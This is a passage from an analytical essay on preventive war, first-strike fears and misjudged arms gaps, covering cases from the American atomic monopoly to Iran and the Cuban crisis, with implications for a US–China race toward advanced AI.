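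A declining state that is undecided about starting a preventive war also has to consider that its rival may attack to forestall one.

This combination is harder to defuse than fear of surprise alone. In a stag hunt, each side can calm the other by showing that it does not want to attack. But a rising state might prove that it is peaceful now and still be unable to promise good terms later, and the declining state will struggle to convince anyone that it will do nothing while its position worsens.

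Powell found that the two fears also work in much the same way. A government that negotiates instead of attacking lets the advantage of striking first pass to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden loss of power (see the summary of his argument in Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007). Suppose two equal states dispute a prize worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of it, and whichever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each can then expect 0.52 from attacking first. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division of it will satisfy both.

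Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement. He notes that even in July 1914, European leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever diplomats agreed, and that they had lived in peace with the same military technology before the crisis. Past peace is less reassuring when the balance is changing. A government that has lived for 20 years with a rival able to strike first may not tolerate another five if it expects that such a strike would then disarm it.

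Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that during a race for advanced AI, fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if that fear were unjustified.

### Does decline cause wars?

In *The Origins of Major War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is one that is militarily dominant but declining, especially if its leaders think the decline will be deep and inevitable. He rejects the theory, which he associates with A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, that a rising challenger attacks as it catches up with the leading power. In his view, the challenger would do better to wait until it could win more easily.

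Copeland argues that German leaders started both world wars only after they saw that Germany was declining. He also finds that a declining great power brought on the hostilities in each of seven major wars before 1900.

Jack Levy argued in a 1987 article, which Fearon cites, that preventive considerations are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Fearon's account of 1914 supports this. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. This fear of decline made the Germans much more willing to risk a war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

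These positions conflict less than they seem to. Copeland mainly explains which state starts a major war, while Levy addresses whether fear of decline is enough to cause one. A list of major wars can't show how often decline leads to war, because it leaves out the declines that ended peacefully. Britain, for instance, did not attack the United States when the American economy overtook its own in the late nineteenth century.

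*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test of whether shifts in power cause preventive war must measure what leaders expected, not just how power was distributed. A shift that nobody foresaw can't have caused a preventive war, and leaders may have fought to prevent a shift that would never have happened.

States let rivals rise partly because war is costly. Dong Sun Lee, who studied fourteen shifts in power among great powers over the past two centuries, argues that the risk of war depends mainly on the declining state's military strategy. A state that plans to win by manoeuvre can hope for a quick victory, which corresponds to a low c in the two-period example. A state that plans to wear its enemy down has to expect a long and expensive war, which corresponds to a high c.

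Leaders may also care less about the future than the models assume. With a war cost of 0.1, the declining state in the two-period example fights only if it values next year's prize at more than about 43 percent of this year's. A politician who expects a successor to face the decline may well value next year's prize less than that.

Allies can offset a decline. If an ally would keep the declining state's later chance of winning at 60 percent or more, the state loses its reason to fight now. Other great powers can also deter it from attacking, since it may have to fight several of them at once. Copeland therefore expects that in a world of several great powers, a declining state will start a major war only if it has marked military superiority. In a world of only two, he thinks it might attack when the sides are roughly equal, or even when it is weaker.

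A state can also keep up by building more weapons, but it may have to pay for them indefinitely. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

A declining state can also gain time to learn what its rival wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that adopts limited containment, a policy short of war that reduces what a hostile rival gains by feigning friendship. Cooperation by the rising state then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and it can dissuade the declining state from war even when the expected shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational in this model only when the two states' goals are known to be incompatible. Fearon's model assumes this condition, since both states already know they want the same prize.

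## Misjudging who is ahead

A government acts on the balance of power it perceives, which may be far from the real one. American leaders raced to close or prevent a German lead in the Second World War and a Soviet lead in the 1950s, but neither rival was ahead.

### The security dilemma

Fear of this kind spreads easily because states often can't protect themselves without alarming others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Before 1914 British ministers saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion, but they often overlooked that their own fleet could already cut off German trade.

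Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst for states that could not survive misplaced trust in a rival. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does. American officials split over the hydrogen bomb partly on this point. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to stay safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

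The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell a rival's offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis combined these into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. | Arming alarms others, but both sides can still be fairly safe. |
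| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay, so everyone has to watch closely. | The safest case. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they build. |

Jervis followed the same reasoning that led McNamara to welcome Soviet retaliatory forces. He regarded the submarine missiles of the 1970s as defensive because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not attack other submarines. Missiles have since become more accurate, as Lieber and Press describe, which undermines his example.

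Leaders can misjudge which case they are in. European governments before 1914 believed that attack had the advantage. Jervis argues that they would have found themselves in the safest case if they had understood their own weapons. Ignorance can also reduce the pressure to strike first. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were.

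States can also overlook the option of restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the Persian–Afghan border compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would. Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis towards building.

### The German bomb

German chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would be the first to turn the discovery into a weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and, from 1940, controlled the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful for reactors.

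The German and American programmes diverged in 1942. The German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and Speer paid for little more than modest work on a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction. That summer the US Army began to take over the American project, which eventually cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

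By January 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted stronger proof. He got it in November, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

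The first American test was still eight months away, but the work continued because the project had other purposes by then. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. They would also have to justify the large sum they had spent, and some expected the bomb to give them more leverage over the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied. He later recalled that many others stayed simply to find out whether the bomb would work.

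Racing was probably the right decision in 1942, given how little the Allies knew and what a German bomb would have meant. Fear of that bomb started the race, but other things kept it going, so the race continued after evidence removed the fear.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 the Soviet Union showed its new Bison bomber at an air display near Moscow. According to a well-known account, ten planes flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts also estimated how many heavy bombers Soviet factories could build, and tended to assume they would build that many. In 1955 and 1956 they projected at least 500 by about 1960.

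From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found few of the new bombers. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile, and fear of a Soviet lead in missiles replaced the fear of a lead in bombers. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The U-2s could photograph only part of the country, so analysts could not rule out missiles they had not found.

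Satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. In June 1961 American intelligence still put the number of Soviet launchers at between 50 and 100. In September, with better photographs, it lowered the figure to between 10 and 25. By most later counts, even that was too high:

| | American projection | Soviet force in 1961 | American force at the end of 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | at least 500 by about 1960 | fewer than 200 | nearly 600 |
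| Intercontinental missiles | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 | about four launchers | about 60 |

The United States also had about 900 medium bombers and at least 80 missiles on submarines. The gap was large and in America's favour.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration kept building missiles after satellite images had disproved it. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up too, partly in response, and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. American analysts had meanwhile overcorrected, and Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that their 1960s forecasts had usually underestimated the Soviet buildup.

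### Stock, growth and intention

Governments can overestimate how many weapons a rival has, how fast it is building more, and how likely it is to exploit a lead. American fears of a bomber gap in the 1950s came mainly from overestimating how fast the Soviet Union would build bombers. In June 1961 American intelligence also overestimated the number of intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union already had, by a factor of more than ten. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, but they had good reason to think that Hitler would use one if he got it.

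These mistakes multiply. Suppose a rival has 10 missiles and doubles its force each year, so it will have 80 in three years. If a government thinks the rival has 20 missiles and that the rival's force triples each year, it will expect 540. If the government also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will exploit a lead, when the real chance is 10 percent, that error will exaggerate its fear by another factor of five.

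Better intelligence corrects errors about the current size of a rival's arsenal more easily than errors about its growth or the rival's intentions. One set of photographs may settle how many launchers exist. Measuring growth takes repeated observation, and any figure for the future is still a forecast. Photographs don't show intentions, so officials often infer them from the weapons. During the missile gap, some also inferred the weapons from the intentions. They were sure that the Soviet Union wanted superiority, so they assumed that it was building missiles as fast as it could and hiding any that hadn't been found. The Soviet Union had built few of its first intercontinental missiles, which were cumbersome and slow to fuel, and was waiting for better ones.

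### Would a faster race make AI less ambiguous?

AI is harder to count than missiles. The same computers and much of the same software can serve attack, defence or commerce, so AI belongs in the top row of Jervis's table. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is therefore the long, unclear period before AGI arrives. States that can't tell what their rivals have or intend will tend to assume the worst. Her example is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty accompanied repeated crises.

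She concludes that faster development could be safer if rivals could track each other's progress through test results, the scale of training and the use of computing power. AGI might then make relations more stable by forecasting how a blockade or sanctions would escalate. Rivals with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

The argument depends on how much racing would add to the danger. Suppose the unclear period carries a 2 percent risk of war each year and would last 20 years, for a total risk of about 33 percent. If racing shortened it to five years but raised the yearly risk to 5 percent, the total would fall to 23 percent. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, it would rise to 41 percent. In this example, racing makes war less likely overall only if the yearly risk stays below about 8 percent.

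Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that leading companies now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas they sometimes used to hold models back for months. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the unclear period is already short, and racing could shorten it very little.

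The missile gap supports Kreps's case for clarity but not for speed. Satellites dispelled the belief in a gap without needing Soviet permission, and they would have worked just as well if the Soviet Union had been building slowly. Racing may also reduce openness. Kreps accepts that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that does not, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy.

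They also doubt that the ambiguity would clear up so easily. Researchers still measure AI capabilities imprecisely, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then expect to win. If each side's losses from a war would equal a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over, no settlement can satisfy both once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 percent, as they would if each side put its chances at 65 percent.

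But ambiguity might also restrain governments. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make them slower to attack a rival's programme, though also slower to guard against losing control of their own. Clear evidence that a rival was about to succeed would remove that restraint.

### Is China racing?

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They argue that the story of a Chinese race comes largely from Americans, including technology companies that benefit from it. Similarly, in the 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength.

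The Chinese government most visibly promotes the use of AI. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers, and most of the industry, care more about cheap models, wide adoption and machines that act in the physical world. In December 2026, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа reported figures from China's industry ministry that fit this account in *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. According to those figures, more than 30 percent of the country's large industrial firms now use AI under a programme that began in late 2025.

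Others think this account misses the government's aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) cites state funding for computing centres and research, and a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that superintelligence is the ultimate goal. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also says that the national government aims to build AGI. The companies' ambitions are plain, but they do not by themselves show that the government shares them. CSET also warns that the United States has no reliable system for tracking China's progress.

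The evidence since October is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post on the Chinese debate (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that in November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown. The post also describes Chinese laboratories openly discussing self-improving AI, one of which, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (sia.ru) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected limits that would hold back development but supported them for systems that might change their own goals.

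Refusing to slow down is different from racing, but a rival may struggle to tell them apart. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes interest in AGI as a bottom-up movement that is gradually gaining influence in Beijing, where leaders are still exploring the idea. Rendall and colleagues' claim therefore still seems right about the government, but it is weaker for the leading laboratories. Chinese restrictions on model exports are one development to watch. Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), but press reports suggested that Beijing was considering restricting exports of the most advanced ones.

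Americans also worry about how close China is. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with the best Western models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian replies that they have consistently been months behind in evaluations over the past year. Both can be true if the gap shrank earlier and then stopped shrinking.

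Qian thinks that Americans keep mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for capabilities, much as the analysts of 1955 counted factory capacity as bombers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into comparable computing. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

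Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at a summit chaired by Xi Jinping on 19 November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it. A Chinese official who heard that could reasonably conclude that the United States, at least, was racing.

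## Preventive attacks considered, rejected and carried out since 1945

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own. Few governments since have had a clearer motive to attack preventively, but the United States did not. Neither superpower attacked China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Israel later bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants.

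### The American monopoly

The United States first tried to prevent a nuclear arms race by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority could inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

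The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. Each side would have taken the greater risk under the other's proposal. The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to stop its work and admit inspectors, trusting the United States to disarm later, while the Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm and trust the Soviet Union not to build bombs in secret. A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

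In an article of October 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a confederation led by the United States. If the Soviet Union refused to join after time for "mature consideration", he wrote, war would be justified and a pretext would be easy to find. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve times between 1945 and 1949 that Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control of nuclear weapons.

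In 1953 Russell denied ever having advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. But when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had favoured it, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). In a letter that May, reprinted in The Spectator's *Philosophic doubt* (1970), he explained his denial by saying that he had completely forgotten his earlier view and had read his own words from 1947 "with amazement".

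Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's position. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins reads Russell as saying that the West should fight unless the Soviet Union agreed, under threat of war, to international controls. He does not mind if others call this a form of preventive war, provided they understand the condition. The distinction between such a threat and preventive war matters most if the threat is likely to work. Blitz finds that Russell's estimates of the chance of war ranged from low to high, and when they were high, making the threat came close to choosing war.

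Some American officers favoured attacking without an ultimatum. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, argues that American war plans of the time aimed to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, not to deter one. No defence could stop every bomber, so destroying Soviet bombers on the ground seemed logical. In 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the United States to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those passages for President Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them.

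In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post.

Truman said in a broadcast that September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Such a war would also probably have been long, with heavy losses, even before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. The United States had only about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

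The first Soviet test, in August 1949, did not end the debate, because the United States still had a large lead. In his 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that worry about losing this lead influenced American policy until about 1954. On his account, officials avoided a showdown in 1950 and 1951, when they thought the country was weak, and became bolder once it had rearmed. Fear of decline can therefore affect how much risk a government takes in a crisis, even if it never orders a preventive attack.

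President Eisenhower considered preventive war in September 1953, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. He wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of an endless arms race might drive the United States into war or dictatorship. If so, its leaders would have to consider whether they had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. In Powell's model, a state that cannot afford to deter its rival forever has the same motive to attack.

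Eisenhower decided against preventive war with the Soviet Union. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government. That August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and by the end of the year official policy ruled it out. Both he and Truman had moral as well as practical objections, so it is hard to know what either would have done if a quick victory with few losses had been possible.

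### China's programme, 1960–64

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s, according to one of his advisers. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials did much more than discuss an attack, although Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later described the discussions as mere talk.

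In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to sign a test ban. The list included sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike. But General Curtis LeMay, who sent the report, called overt force "unrealistic". China might not keep to a treaty it had signed under threat, and it would probably retaliate if the United States acted alone. The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might lead to a quick Chinese surrender instead of escalation.

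In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. The Americans and the Nationalist government on Taiwan also discussed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down.

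Until late 1963 nobody had carefully analysed how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. The United States could devastate China, but China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would probably remain cautious. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes a passage saying that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry".

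In April 1964 Johnson examined the options for attacking China's nuclear plants. Bombers would need many flights to destroy the known plants, and there might be undiscovered ones. China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. A successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild it underground with better air defences.

The short delay matters because the simple models of preventive war assume that victory removes the threat permanently. Suppose a rival's arsenal would bring a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster with a loss of 1,000. Preventing that arsenal for 30 years would avoid an expected loss of about 260, but a five-year delay would avoid only about 49. If a raid carried a 10 percent risk of a war with a loss of 600, its expected loss would be 60, so it would be worthwhile if it ended the programme but not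 if it delayed it by five years.

American intelligence was also worse than Johnson realised. Analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium and mistakenly believed that Baotou had a reactor to make it. Johnson thought a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, and he described the uranium plant at Lanzhou as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. But Lanzhou had begun producing highly enriched uranium in January 1964, so a successful raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that was making the material for the bomb.

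On 15 September 1964 President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for other reasons, or of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The American election may also have encouraged restraint, since Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace. On 25 September the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

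Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and China's later behaviour fits Robert Johnson's forecast much better than Kennedy's fears. George Rathjens, an American arms control official, objected at the time that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the danger that other countries would follow China. India did test a nuclear device in 1974, but it is far from certain that delaying China's programme by a few years would have prevented this.

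### Soviet threats against China, 1969

The Soviet Union had a more immediate reason to worry about a nuclear-armed China, because the two countries were fighting along their border. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), Mao Zedong wanted to deter Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression, and over the following months they offered to negotiate while also hinting at a nuclear attack.

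On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants. Burr (2001) published the American record of the conversation. The State Department thought the chance of such an attack was below 50 percent and treated the question as a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not have asked it lightly.

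A Soviet attack on China would have been risky even though the Soviet arsenal was far larger. American specialists thought an attack could not permanently remove the Chinese threat. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned that China would respond with a war that would "know no boundaries". Gerson finds that China had little confidence in its few nuclear weapons and relied mainly on its huge population and the prospect of a long conventional war to deter a nuclear attack.

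It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders intended to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. Chinese leaders then took the threat seriously and agreed to talks.

Chinese leaders began to fear that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The Soviet threat may have been meant to bring about negotiations, but it had also made an accidental war more likely.

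The American role is disputed. History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian* reports Liu Chenshan's unconfirmed claim that the Soviet Union backed down after the United States warned that an attack would start a third world war. Nixon did put American nuclear forces on a secret alert in October 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* describes two possible reasons for the alert, deterring a Soviet attack on China and making Moscow press North Vietnam to negotiate.

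### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said he had acted to prevent another Holocaust. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Dan Reiter and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer have argued that Saddam Hussein responded with a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. By Reiter's figures, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and that the reactor might have given him a second route to one. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war, when inspectors found and dismantled what remained.

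In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which American intelligence believed North Korea had helped to build. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined because his intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel then kept quiet about the attack so that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would feel less pressure to retaliate. Assad denied that the building had been a reactor and did not retaliate.

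Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, so the delay was much longer than most forecasts of what bombing can achieve. But civil war broke out in 2011, and Syria might have been unable to finish a weapons programme even without the raid.

Iran was a much harder target, with many sites, thousands of trained staff and an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, scientists, missiles and air defences on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck Fordow and two other sites on 22 June. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

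The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Bombing can destroy a plant, but it can't easily remove knowledge or hidden material. Much depends on about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, international inspectors could no longer verify where it was.

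On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a campaign much larger than the 2025 attacks, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on Israel and Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The campaign had wider aims than delaying a bomb, so it is a poor test of what a limited preventive attack can achieve.

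### What separates the attacks from the restraint

The cases differ in several ways that matter to a government considering an attack:

| Case | Feared shift in power | Ability to destroy the programme | Expected retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Very large: loss of the monopoly, then of the lead | Poor without a long war | Invasion of Western Europe, later also atomic attack | No attack |
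| US and China, 1963–64 | Disputed: Kennedy feared a large shift, Robert Johnson a small one | Doubtful, with a delay of four or five years | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Moderate: growth of a small arsenal | Temporary damage | A long land war, perhaps with some nuclear weapons | Threats only |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Large: a hostile state's first bomb | Good against the reactor | Low | Attack |
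| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Large: a hostile state's first bomb | Good against the reactor | Low if Israel kept quiet | Attack |
| Israel, the US and Iran, 2025 | Large: a hostile state's first bomb | Partial | Missile attacks that defences could limit | Attack |

Governments held back where they expected serious retaliation or a long war, and attacked where they expected to limit the damage to themselves. Israel's policy towards Iran also fits this pattern. Israel considered an attack between about 2010 and 2012 but held back, at a time when Iran's ally Hezbollah could have fired tens of thousands of rockets from Lebanon. By the time it attacked in June 2025, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences. Iran had also moved closer to a bomb, so the lower risk of attacking was not the only change.

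Six cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, especially since several factors varied together. Iraq and Syria were less able to retaliate than China, but their reactors were also easier to destroy. Begin thought Israel's survival was at stake, while American officials in 1964 had largely concluded that they could live with a Chinese bomb. The Syrian case suggests that the stakes matter apart from the risk of retaliation and the ease of destroying the target. Bush and the Israeli leaders knew about the same reactor, but only the Israelis thought it dangerous enough to bomb despite doubts about whether Syria had a weapons programme.

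Those doubts can discourage an attack or encourage one. They helped restrain Bush in 2007, and the gaps in American intelligence on China were one of Robert Johnson's arguments against a raid. But a government that fears being wrong about a rival's progress may attack early, as Debs and Monteiro argue about Iraq in 2003.

The restraint of the nuclear powers is also weaker evidence for cases in which a state could lose everything by waiting. In 1964 the United States expected to keep an overwhelming ability to retaliate against China for many years, and in 1969 the Soviet Union had a similar advantage over China. Truman and Eisenhower faced a more dangerous rival in the Soviet Union, but they could still hope to deter it after it had built its own bombs. None of these governments expected its rival to gain a permanent ability to disarm it, which some strategists fear a lead in AI could provide.

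## Crises and false alarms between nuclear rivals

Governments that considered preventive attacks usually had months or years to think. In a crisis, a government may have days, and after a missile warning only minutes. If fear of a surprise attack could push two nuclear powers into war, it would most likely do so during a crisis or a false alarm.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Soviet Union had secretly sent 36 medium-range missiles, which could reach Washington. It had also sent about 100 nuclear warheads for shorter-range weapons, and American officials did not know about these warheads. President Kennedy blockaded further weapons shipments and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly assured him that the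 United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

The United States was far ahead in weapons that could reach the other side's homeland. McNamara later put the numbers at about 5,000 American warheads and 300 Soviet ones. Other counts put the American figure nearer 3,500, but all of them show a large American lead. The Soviet Union had at most about 40 intercontinental missiles, which were slow to prepare for launch, and roughly 150 long-range bombers that would have had to get past American air defences.

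McNamara said that he and Kennedy never considered a first strike on the Soviet Union, because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived and killed millions of Americans. Even if a surprise attack had destroyed 95 percent of 300 weapons, 15 would have been left. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy would have been risking several American cities over missiles that he might remove in other ways. His advisers argued mainly about whether to blockade Cuba or bomb it.

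The Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to fear a surprise attack, but it had little to gain by striking first. It could not have destroyed enough American weapons to save itself, so it would have suffered about as much whether it struck first or second. The only remaining reason to strike first was to hurt the United States before losing the means to do so, which would matter mainly to a government that thought it was doomed anyway.

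On the night of 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within days. If the attack became an invasion, he argued, the Soviet Union should not give the United States the chance to strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that following this advice would have started a thermonuclear war. He made a deal instead, which supports Powell's point that a frightened government can usually give way rather than strike.

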